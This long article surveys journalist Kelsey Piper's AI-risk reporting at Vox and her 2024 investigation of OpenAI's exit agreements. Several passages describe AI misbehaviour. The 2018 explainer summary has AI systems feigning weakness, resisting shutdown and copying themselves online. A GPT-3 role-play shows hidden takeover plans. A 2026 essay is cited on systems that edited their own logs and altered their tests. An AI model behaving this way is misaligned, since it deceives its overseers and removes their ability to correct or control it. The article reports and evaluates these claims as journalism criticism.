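# Kelsey Piper's reporting on AI risk at Vox's Future Perfect, 2018–2025

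## Kelsey Piper and Vox's Future Perfect section

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who wrote about artificial intelligence, among other subjects, for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. She joined the section at its launch in October 2018 and became a staff writer at The Argument, a new publication, in August 2025. Her AI work is known mainly for a 2018 explainer on why some researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity, and for her reporting on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2024 she revealed the contracts OpenAI used to keep departing employees from criticising it.

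Future Perfect took its outlook from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members at first focused on directing charitable money to the world's poor, and many later turned to AI. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) sketches this history. They turned to AI because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who fear AI for this reason are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment is hard partly because a language model learns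 patterns from vast amounts of text instead of following behaviour that engineers wrote line by line, and the engineers cannot fully determine what it has learned.

### How the section began

The idea for the section came before its funding. In *Future Perfect*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in October 2019, Piper traced it to a running argument between Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein when both worked at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether the Senate procedure they were covering really mattered, and Klein would answer that if they covered what really mattered, they would never write about anything but malaria. Klein went on to co-found Vox, and Matthews wrote for it, including a piece on why he had given a kidney to a stranger. Piper described both men as effective altruists. When the Rockefeller Foundation offered a grant for journalism that stepped back from the news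 cycle, they accepted it.

The grant was $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matt Herrick, a spokesman for the foundation, described it as a way to explore what new philanthropists achieve when they make large bets against poverty, and did not mention AI. Vox launched the section on 15 October 2018 with a podcast, a twice-weekly newsletter and three writers: Matthews, Abby Higgins and Piper. The first day's articles included an interview with Bill Gates and a piece on epidemics by the official who had run the Obama administration's response to Ebola. Matthews told Nieman Lab that the usual newspaper sections gave too little room to some subjects with large effects on people. He also mentioned animal welfare, which he thought editors treated as a topic for animal rights supporters.

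Piper compared Future Perfect to sports journalism, which assumes that its readers care about sport. Future Perfect would assume that its readers cared about the most important questions in the world. The name separated the section somewhat from effective altruism, which both sides wanted. Effective altruists did not want the public to see a news section as representing them, and Vox did not want to run a project that chose its articles by how much good they would do.

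Before joining Future Perfect, Piper had run the effective altruism (EA) group at Stanford University as a student, led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting company for software engineers, and for years kept a blog called The Unit of Caring. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on careers that do good, she said that she "joined Future Perfect for EA reasons" and had thought it was one of the best ways she could improve the world.

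Piper wrote about factory farming, dangerous biological research, science funding and voting systems as well as AI, and most days she sent her editor about three story ideas. By late 2019 the section was publishing three or four articles a week. She told the conference that about 10,000 people read almost everything in it, while the most popular pieces reached millions. AI articles did "pretty well", better than those on global health. Vox expected every article to make sense to a smart reader with no background, which ruled out the kind of piece effective altruists wrote for one another.

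### Who paid for it

Donors have paid part of the section's costs from the start. A reference page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists four major donors up to 2023. It omits a fifth, the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* examined the foundation's grant in December 2022, after FTX had collapsed and police had arrested him.

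| Years | Donor | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Rockefeller Foundation | $380,000 over 14 months to start the section |
| 2020 | James McClave | An individual donor |
| 2020–2021 | Animal Charity Evaluators | A group that assesses animal charities |
| 2021–2023, and again or still in March 2026 | BEMC Foundation | Its major funder was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic |
| 2022 | Building a Stronger Future (the Bankman-Fried family foundation) | $200,000 for a reporting project in 2023; Vox had spent $14,000 before it stopped the project |

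Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety work. Fortune (2022) reported that his FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a good deal of AI safety research. He also led a $580 million investment round for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded to build powerful AI models and study how to keep them from doing harm. But his grant to Future Perfect can hardly have shaped the section's view of AI, because it came in August 2022, FTX failed that November, and the project it funded spent $14,000.

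The BEMC money matters more because it lasted. In its 2026 article, Vox disclosed the foundation's link to an early Anthropic investor without naming the person. The investor may be McClave, the 2020 donor, who took part in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to the EA Forum. A link to an Anthropic investor is arguably more awkward for a newsroom than a link to a funder of safety research, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which Piper's best-known investigation embarrassed. BEMC was a donor in 2023 and 2026, so it was probably also one in May 2024, when that investigation ran.

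### A reporter from the movement

Piper came out of effective altruism and wrote for a section that effective altruists had conceived and wealthy donors partly funded. She spent years telling the public about the dangers of AI, which effective altruists wanted the public to take seriously. Critics can argue that this arrangement biased the coverage without claiming that anyone gave an order, because the bias could enter earlier, when a donor picks a section to support or an editor picks a writer.

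Piper's own remarks partly support the objection. In the 2019 talk she worried that publicity about AI or biological weapons could do harm, and said that on these topics she wanted "to be in tune with the opinions of the EA community". She asked listeners to email her when they thought an article was a mistake. Good reporters want experts to point out errors, but they less often say they want to be in tune with a movement they cover.

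The same dispute spread through the press in late 2025. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Max Tani (2025) reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about a story on its legal threats against nonprofit critics. The reporter's salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms, and one of Tarbell's funders, a group that warns of AI risks, appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI's allies argued that newsrooms were slanting their coverage in return for free labour. Tarbell replied that it never directs assignments or angles. Tani credited its fellows with real scoops but thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an outside body with a point of view. Vox employed Future Perfect's writers itself, but the same concern applies there.

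Defector instead objected to an economy in which newsrooms depend on donations from rich people to survive, and dismissed the suggestion that Bankman-Fried had bought anyone's loyalty. Its criticism applies to American journalism as a whole and does not depend on the quality of Future Perfect's articles.

The most detailed early criticism of the section came from inside the effective altruism movement. In *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*, the forum user kbog (2019) reviewed half a dozen articles and found too little effective altruism in them. Matthews had written that nuclear war could wipe out much or all of humankind, which kbog called unsubstantiated. kbog also objected that a colleague's article on Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor assumed "progressive" policies were good without measuring their effects, and that a review of a book about marijuana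 had no serious connection to the movement's concerns. Some of this was harsh, and kbog softened "poor" to "flawed" after learning that the main target, an essay on whether to kill Hitler as a baby, dated from 2015. Several commenters replied that an article can depart from the movement's priorities and still be sound journalism.

The critique exempted Piper, whose articles it said were "generally valuable and ought to be shared". Aaron Gertler, one of the section's defenders, added that as far as he knew she had arrived with no experience in journalism but with strong knowledge of the subject, and that she had written most of the section's central pieces on effective altruist causes. The thread is decent evidence that Future Perfect as a whole was not a mouthpiece for effective altruism, since effective altruists complained about it, but it also shows that the writer they trusted most was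 the one who covered AI.

### The replies

Piper told Wiblin and Harris that the Rockefeller Foundation had not given Vox much editorial direction, and that journalists should not take instructions from donors.

That wording allows for a little direction. Matthews later went further, writing that the section owns its content and keeps editorial independence under all of its grants. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust. One commenter in the 2019 thread pointed out that it was hard to praise or blame Vox without knowing the terms of the Rockefeller grant.

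Vox also disclosed in its 2026 article on Anthropic and OpenAI that its donor BEMC, which is backed by an Anthropic investor, had no editorial input. Readers can then decide how much to discount the coverage. However, disclosing a donor does not address the influence of a writer's own convictions, which Piper never hid.

She also replied that the section's aims were wider than the movement's. "We're not an effective altruist outlet," she told Wiblin and Harris, and the range of articles that annoyed kbog supports this. In the 2019 talk she added that if GiveWell, a charity evaluator that effective altruists admire, turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, Future Perfect would cover it in detail.

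Something close to that happened three years later, in November 2022. Days after FTX went bankrupt, Piper published an exchange of direct messages with Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, who had also funded her section. Defector's article noted that he had frankly admitted that autumn to a cynical approach to philanthropy. Her willingness to publish counts in her favour, though by then he had lost his fortune and his reputation. Investigating him in August, when the grant arrived, would have been a harder test.

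The objection should worry readers more in an explainer than in a story about a leaked contract, whose text is the same whoever publishes it. The writer of an explainer decides which experts to call and how much weight to give them, so her sympathies can influence the article without readers noticing.

### Vox Media's deal with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper published leaked OpenAI documents, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the multi-year agreement let OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archive. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT would also draw on Vox Media's sites in its answers, with credit and links, and the two companies would build products together for readers and advertisers. The companies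 did not disclose how much OpenAI would pay.

The New York Magazine Union (2024), whose members work for another Vox Media title, said they had not known such a deal was under consideration before the announcement. Companies rarely settle a multi-year licence in a week, so the talks were presumably under way while Vox was running Piper's reports. If so, Vox published damaging stories about a company while its owner was negotiating a deal with that company.

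Vox has a standing disclosure that Vox Media is one of several publishers with OpenAI agreements and that "our reporting remains editorially independent." A 2026 article carrying this disclosure suggests that OpenAI's stance on domestic surveillance owes more to opportunism than to principle. It also reports that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could no longer understand and control them. The article was unfavorable to both Vox Media's partner, OpenAI, and the donor's investment, Anthropic, but a colleague wrote it after Piper had left, so it is weak evidence about earlier coverage.

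### The move to The Argument

Piper's title at Vox changed from senior writer to contributing editor before she left. A July 2024 copy of her Vox author page, *Kelsey Piper*, lists her as a senior writer. In August 2025, Tani (2025) called her a former contributing editor for Future Perfect in *The left gets a new publication*.

The Argument launched on 18 August 2025 under Jerusalem Demsas, formerly of The Atlantic, to make the case for liberalism against the populist right. Piper joined as a staff writer, and the publication's *The Team* lists her subjects as AI, technology, science and politics. Demsas told Tani that the company had raised about $4 million at a valuation of $20 million. The investors were Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures (the vehicle of the former Enron trader John Arnold), Patrick Collison (co-founder of the payments company Stripe), Rachel Pritzker, Simone Coxe, Susan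 Mandel, John Wolthuis and Gaurav Kapadia. Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures also gave a grant.

Open Philanthropy is the funder most relevant to her AI coverage. It manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the funders of the Tarbell Center. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Piper therefore faced the same question about her funders at her new job. Within a week, *A Losing "Argument"* (Silverman, 2025) raised it in The Nation, attacking the magazine as a venture of billionaires and the rationalists who admire them. The article described her years of work at Vox as "tech-boosting columns", although her best-known articles warned about AI and exposed OpenAI's contracts.

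## Explainers, interviews and coverage of AI laboratories

### The 2018 explainer

The best known of those warnings is *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018. Piper had several weeks to write it and several more to revise it, whereas she normally tried to finish something every working day. She told Wiblin and Harris that her editor began by listing about ten questions that a smart reader might have after hearing only that effective altruists worried about AI. The published article answers nine in more than 5,000 words.

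Piper starts with what AI is and whether a computer could ever be as smart as a person. Researchers had once built separate tools for recognising pictures, processing language and playing games, but by 2018 the same learning methods worked for all three tasks. Nobody yet knew how to design a system that could find its way through an unfamiliar building to a particular person's desk, or read a book and retain its ideas. But Piper attributes much of the field's slow progress to a shortage of computing power, and the cost of that power was falling about tenfold every ten years.

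She then asks the reader to imagine an AI that is worse than people at everything except building AI systems. It builds a better AI engineer, which builds an even better one, so a system that started behind humans may soon be far ahead of them. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described it in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Piper told Wiblin and Harris that she thought a sudden leap of this kind was quite likely, but she did not want her case to depend on it because many readers find the idea complicated or dubious.

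Most of the argument rests on her answer to the third question, how AI could wipe us out. In her account, this could happen without malice, because a system given a goal may find an effective way to reach it that people would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, had collected real cases of this. In one, researchers tried to teach simulated creatures to jump by rewarding them for getting their feet high off the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips.

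Piper next draws on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2009 that some actions help with almost any goal. A chess program wins more games with more computing power and none if someone turns it off, so a capable enough program would have reason to acquire more computing power and prevent a shutdown. Her extreme example is a system asked to estimate a number with high confidence. It could be more confident if it used all the world's computers, and releasing a biological weapon would free them for its use.

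Piper moves too quickly from simulated creatures that evolved into tall poles to a hypothetical AI that releases a biological weapon. She writes that AI systems already try to preserve themselves and gather resources, and cites "weird glitches in games". The glitches support half of the argument, that systems exploit badly written goals. They do not show systems protecting themselves or acquiring power, and in 2018 that half rested on Omohundro's reasoning.

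Piper argued that switching off an AI system might not work. A smart system could predict that nervous operators would try to shut it down, and would therefore give reassuring replies or act less capable than it was. If it had internet access, it could send copies of itself elsewhere, and then shutting down any one computer would not help. She expected developers to connect their systems anyway, because the internet supplies training data and a connected system earns money. Careful developers could keep theirs offline, but everyone would still be exposed to the risks taken by the least careful one. She also did not expect a smarter AI to work out morality for itself, because it might understand human values perfectly well and still pursue the goals its training had given it.

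Piper mostly cites people who were already worried about AI: Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley; Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. She disclosed that she had donated to MIRI in 2017 and 2018. She gives sceptics less space. She cites an op-ed by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, and she quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, mainly to point out that even he wanted people working on precautions.

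Still, she concedes that there is no expert consensus, that researchers disagree about how soon advanced AI will come and how badly it could go, and that investigating some open questions might make it look much less scary. She also grants that scientists can predict climate change with more confidence. Her claim that most experts in the AI field see a much larger risk of extinction from AI than from climate change is less well supported, because she cites the views of people who study existential risk, a different and much smaller group.

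Piper draws the modest conclusion that, whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework." An explainer can support a conclusion like that by setting out the reasoning and showing that serious people accept it, though it cannot show that they are right.

### The 2022 explainer

Piper returned to the subject in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with "AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating". She now had many more advances to cite. DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structure of almost every known protein, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generally succeeded where its predecessor, GPT-2, had failed. Most of that improvement had come from making the models bigger. Engineers did not understand the bigger models any better, and often could not say why a small change had helped.

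The argument had also become more precise. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had argued that ordinary training rewards a system for behaviour that looks good to its trainers, so it may learn to satisfy them while ignoring what they intended. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith compared a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but, unlike the AI, does not resist cleanup. Open Philanthropy later invested in The Argument, so Piper's sources and her later funders overlapped.

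She also quoted Russell's mathematical version of the danger. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a tiny gain in the objective. A factory controller set only to maximise output may drain a river to raise output by a fraction of a percent. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the optimal solution can be terrible for them.

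The most striking new evidence came from a summer 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median respondent thought AI more likely to be good than bad, but 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that its effects would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Piper wrote of researchers who saw a 10 percent chance that their work would lead to human extinction, but the question had offered extinction only as an example of an extremely bad result. She also called the respondents the smartest people working on AI, which a survey of researchers cannot establish.

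A reader on the EA Forum thought the article was one of the best introductions for newcomers, but noticed that it also left out that a quarter of the researchers had put the chance at zero. The same reader followed her link for the claim that college professors were "tearing their hair out" over AI essays and found an article on how chatbots could do homework, which didn't mention professors despairing. The reader also thought Russell's passage would lose people without a mathematical background, and that one section made DeepMind look more safety-conscious than OpenAI, perhaps wrongly. The homework link is a small slip, but the omitted survey result matters more because the survey was her main evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

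### Hype and distraction

Many critics reject this kind of warning. They argue that talk of extinction advertises AI by making it sound more powerful than it is, and that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made both complaints in 2023, after Elon Musk and other technology figures signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI development. It pointed out that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried had both won attention as prophets of an AI apocalypse. It also cited critics who accused the letter's signatories of putting imagined disasters ahead of racist and sexist bias in existing systems.

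The magazine was criticising a genre and did not name Piper, and parts of its criticism do not apply to her. She had no AI product to promote. Her argument also did not require machines to be conscious, a requirement the magazine treated as a reason for doubt. In her 2022 article she had already quoted Russell's view that the danger lies in a system's ability to make high-quality decisions, whether or not it is conscious. But the magazine also traced the fear of AI to LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, and urged readers to be sceptical of ideas from a small and single-minded community. That criticism does apply to Piper, who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute.

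Piper had answered the charge of distraction in 2018 by treating bias and extinction as the same problem at different scales. A system that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions are biased too. It does what its training taught it, which is not what people wanted. She told Wiblin and Harris that scaling up such techniques "will mean scaling up the failure modes." But she said that whether a self-driving car might run down somebody's grandmother was a different sort of problem, and that it would be misleading to exploit that fear in arguments about AI safety.

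This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns conflict in principle, but it doesn't settle how an editor or a government should divide money and attention between them. On that question, Piper argued that AI safety was neglected. By one estimate, about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety in 2018. She compared the field to climate research in which almost everybody managed existing droughts and hardly anybody planned for the future. The comparison was fair at the time, but it becomes less apt as the field grows.

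Piper said in 2019 that she tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible", because stories about the most powerful technology in history might encourage a race to build it. By 2022 she had become more alarmed and was writing the sort of prose that critics of AI panic complain about, such as "this particular mad science might kill us all."

### Trying out the models

Piper also used the models herself. In February 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed her GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict text, and she reported on it in *An AI helped us write this article*. She gave it a sentence and let it write the rest of the article one word at a time. Parts of the result were convincing enough that she would not have been surprised to see them in a newspaper, but it was rough, contained invented quotes and statistics, and wandered further off topic the longer it went on. Sam Bowman,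 a language researcher at New York University who was not involved in the project, confirmed that the model's writing drifted off topic.

Other researchers were annoyed by the press coverage of GPT-2, and more annoyed with OpenAI, which had withheld the full model for fear of misuse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special, so the media should ignore it, and that the secrecy was a bid for publicity. Jeremy Howard had helped develop the methods behind such models and agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier one. But he thought his colleagues had missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned, and he believed a well-funded propagandist could build a copy for about $100,000.

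The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but she described GPT-2's text as astoundingly humanlike. One technology writer mocked the "breathless media coverage" of OpenAI's decision, then tried a larger version of the model six months later and wrote *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen* for The Next Web.

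These complaints were about the coverage in general, and only some of them applied to Piper's article. She called GPT-2 one of the coolest AI systems she had ever seen, joked that it might take her job, and reported record scores that came from OpenAI. But she also told readers plainly that the model could not write true news.

In August 2020 she began *GPT-3, explained* by saying that computers were getting closer to passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In the 2022 explainer she described one of her own experiments with GPT-3, in which she asked the model to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets after its normal replies. When she offered it a job teaching struggling readers, it accepted in a friendly tone, then added a bracketed plan to collect data on the students and learn to control people.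 When she asked about curing cancer, it offered to help and then described, in brackets, an incurable cancer that could kill billions.

Piper wrote that GPT-3 was playing a part she had given it, and she did not claim that it was plotting anything. She said the exchange showed that even a fairly simple model could generate reassurance for one audience and contrary plans for another. That is a fair reading, but the bracketed thoughts were also text generated at her request, and they revealed nothing about the computation that produced either half of the reply. She printed only a few selected exchanges, so readers could not tell how often the model had failed to play the part.

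A simpler test changed her own mind. She told GPT-3 to answer as an extremely intelligent and thoughtful person, and its answers immediately got better. A trial like this shows that one model can do something, which was useful when most readers had never used one, but it is a poor way to measure how good a model is or how often it goes wrong. By early 2025 she was writing for Vox about how much harder it had become to measure progress.

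### Interviewing OpenAI's founders

In 2019 Piper interviewed two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever told her that anyone who wanted the best results on many hard problems had to use deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He called these systems "scalable", meaning that they improved with more data and computing power. Piper quoted him again in 2022, by which time GPT-3 had made the remark look prescient.

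Brockman and Sutskever's public statements on safety that year were broad. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), they wrote that they had designed the company's new structure to help it do good if it succeeded in creating AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models* reported Brockman asking on stage, "How can we make sure that we're applying the right ethics". OpenAI had called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and said that AI researchers would eventually have to work out together what was safe to publish.

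None of these statements gave outsiders a say in OpenAI's decisions or set a standard the company could later fail to meet. An interviewer can get statements on the record and press for detail, but the answers are still the company's account of itself, unlike the contracts Piper obtained in 2024.

### Two forecasts for 2019

In "16 big predictions about 2019", Piper and Dylan Matthews attached a probability to each forecast so that readers could check them a year later, a stricter standard than she could impose on OpenAI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday Mantic Matt Y* that Matthews, Piper and their colleague Sigal Samuel were the first official journalists he knew of to make forecasts this way.

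Two of her forecasts were about AI. She gave a 50 percent chance that DeepMind would make a major advance on a new problem, and a 90 percent chance that fully autonomous cars would not be commercially available, either for sale or as taxis.

Piper's forecast about driverless cars was right. By the end of 2019, Waymo, Google's sister company, was testing driverless rides with a small number of invited passengers, but it did not open them to the public until October 2020. Her reasoning has held up less well. She doubted that the techniques behind other AI gains would help much with driving, but driverless taxis arrived sooner than one would have expected from that view.

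The DeepMind forecast is harder to score, because she had struggled to define a major advance. In January 2019 DeepMind unveiled AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft. A few weeks later she told Wiblin and Harris that she would count it, although it was a smaller step than the company's earlier Go programs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would probably have disagreed, since he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) that 2019 was "not actually a year of big milestones", in AI or in self-driving cars.

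The disagreement doesn't affect her score. The standard measure for such forecasts, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Her forecast about cars scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the DeepMind one scores 0.25 whoever is right, because 50 percent is equally far from both results. Her average is 0.13, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50 percent to every question. That is respectable, but two forecasts, one of them at 50 percent, are very little evidence of her judgement on AI.

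Vox published an assessment of its 2019 predictions and made new ones for 2020. Metaculus turned the new predictions into its *Future Perfect 2020 Series*, which included 17 questions. None were about what AI would be able to do, and the closest was about cities banning facial recognition. This was a missed opportunity, since a few predictions about language models with specific dates would have tested Piper's understanding of AI far better than anything in the explainers.

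### The warnings after eight years

Much of what Piper described in 2018 as a possibility is now routine. Learning methods have become more general, and developers have connected their systems to the internet. Language models can now discuss whole books, an ability she had said nobody knew how to build. Her 2022 claim that larger models would keep overcoming the limits of smaller ones has also held up.

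The warning that AI systems may cheat and conceal it no longer depends on examples involving simulated poles. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, an essay for The Argument in September 2026, Piper listed AI systems that had edited their own logs to hide what they had done, and had taken control of the computers running them to alter their tests, sometimes without being asked to. Recursive self-improvement has also partly begun. Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

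The largest claims remain untested. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, and nobody knows whether AI-run research would speed up without limit or slow down as the easy improvements ran out. It is also unclear how well the 2018 picture of a machine relentlessly pursuing one goal fits today's models, which developers train first on text and then on many different tasks. The behaviour Piper listed in 2026 supports her account of how control could fail, but is only weak evidence that such a failure would end in extinction.

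Piper called for stronger measures as AI systems improved. In 2018 she wanted more research. By 2022 she thought it bizarre that the industry largely regulated itself. She suggested that slowing development of the most powerful systems might help most, though she expected large technology companies to hate the idea and was unsure what else would work.

In the September 2026 essay, she argued that OpenAI and Anthropic intended to hand most AI research to AI systems too numerous and too fast for people to supervise, and she called for regulation of the companies. She described loss of control as the companies' plan, whereas in 2018 she had presented it as an accident that enough preparation might prevent.

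## The May 2024 reports on OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, whom Piper had interviewed five years earlier, resigned from OpenAI. So did Jan Leike, who had led the company's "superalignment" team with him. The team studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever said in a friendly farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike wrote only "I resigned." Other safety researchers had left in the months before, and few had explained why. Outsiders wondered whether the cause was a secret project or delayed fallout from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

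### The first article

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published by Vox on 17 May, Piper explained why former OpenAI employees were keeping quiet about the company. She had seen the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Its non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Its nondisclosure clause forbade them to reveal certain information, including the contract itself, so anyone who signed could not explain their silence.

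Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Patrick McKenzie, who once worked in communications at Stripe, explained how such equity usually works in his podcast interview with Piper, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. Technology workers commonly earn their equity over four years, with a quarter vesting at the end of the first year and the rest month by month. They think of vested equity much as they think of salary already in the bank. Piper told him that she had heard rumours of a non-disparagement agreement years earlier, but was shocked to learn how OpenAI got people to sign it.

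*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces some of the agreements' broad terms. Signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation, and accepted liability for all damages a breach might cause. Accuracy would not obviously have protected them, since a true statement can be disparaging.

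Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AGI approached, and he wanted to remain free to criticise it. Time put the equity he risked at about $2 million, which he estimated was around 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the ordinary confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, but he could speak publicly about the agreement he had refused.

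Piper called the contract "a very clear reason" for the silence of former staff. It was surely one reason, but she made it sound like the only one. Leike published his criticisms of OpenAI's safety culture on the day her article appeared. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, commented under the LessWrong post that the financial threat had never influenced their decisions. In that person's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies and a wish to seem neutral did more to keep researchers quiet.

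### The leaked documents

Five days later, on 22 May, Vox published Piper's *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, which drew on hundreds of pages of contracts and emails to show how the threat worked.

Under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, former employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, so new recruits who noticed the condition could reasonably have taken it for a promise not to sue. The document OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and required them to keep the ban secret.

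Departing employees had little time to study the exit agreement, and most signed it. In two cases Piper reviewed, employees had seven days to sign, although the incorporation papers allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book."

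One man declined and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. A tender offer is an organised chance for holders of a private company's equity to sell it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any stock market, so employees who wanted cash had to wait for one. The most recent, in February 2024, had valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The incorporation papers gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

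Consider a hypothetical employee who leaves with $2 million in vested equity. She could end up in one of three positions.

| What happens | Equity on paper | Cash from the next tender offer | Free to criticise OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs | $2 million | Up to $2 million | No |
| She refuses, and OpenAI cancels her equity | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| She refuses, and OpenAI bars her from selling | $2 million | $0 | Yes |

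OpenAI takes back equity only in the second case. If she signs, it has no need to, and if it bars her from selling, it can truthfully say that she still owns everything she earned. So if the threat of losing equity persuades employees to sign, a company could say that it has never taken back anyone's equity.

The threat does not have to be very believable, either. Suppose she sees only a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel her $2 million in equity. Refusing to sign then has an expected cost of $200,000, which is a lot to pay for the right to make criticisms she may never want to make.

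### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI did not comment before the first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman went further in a post on X on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said the company had never used it, and apologised. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He added that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

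Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff more detail in a message leaked to Piper. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted. But Piper found the restrictive terms in exit papers as recent as 29 April 2024, so OpenAI was still sending them out around the time Kwon said the team had caught the problem.

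On 22 May Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the contracts at a staff meeting. In a fuller statement to Vox that evening, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It messaged former staff the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of them. Piper called the new position "a huge step forward" from Altman's apology, but wanted the company to acknowledge how extensive the practice had been.

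### What Altman knew

Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, 13 months before he wrote that he had not known about the clauses. All three signatures on the signature page Piper found were his. When she asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon sent another apology.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Piper was more careful and wrote that they complicated his claim. His signature proves that he adopted the papers on the company's behalf and could have read them, but not that he did, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. It also doesn't show that he knew what human resources staff were writing to departing employees.

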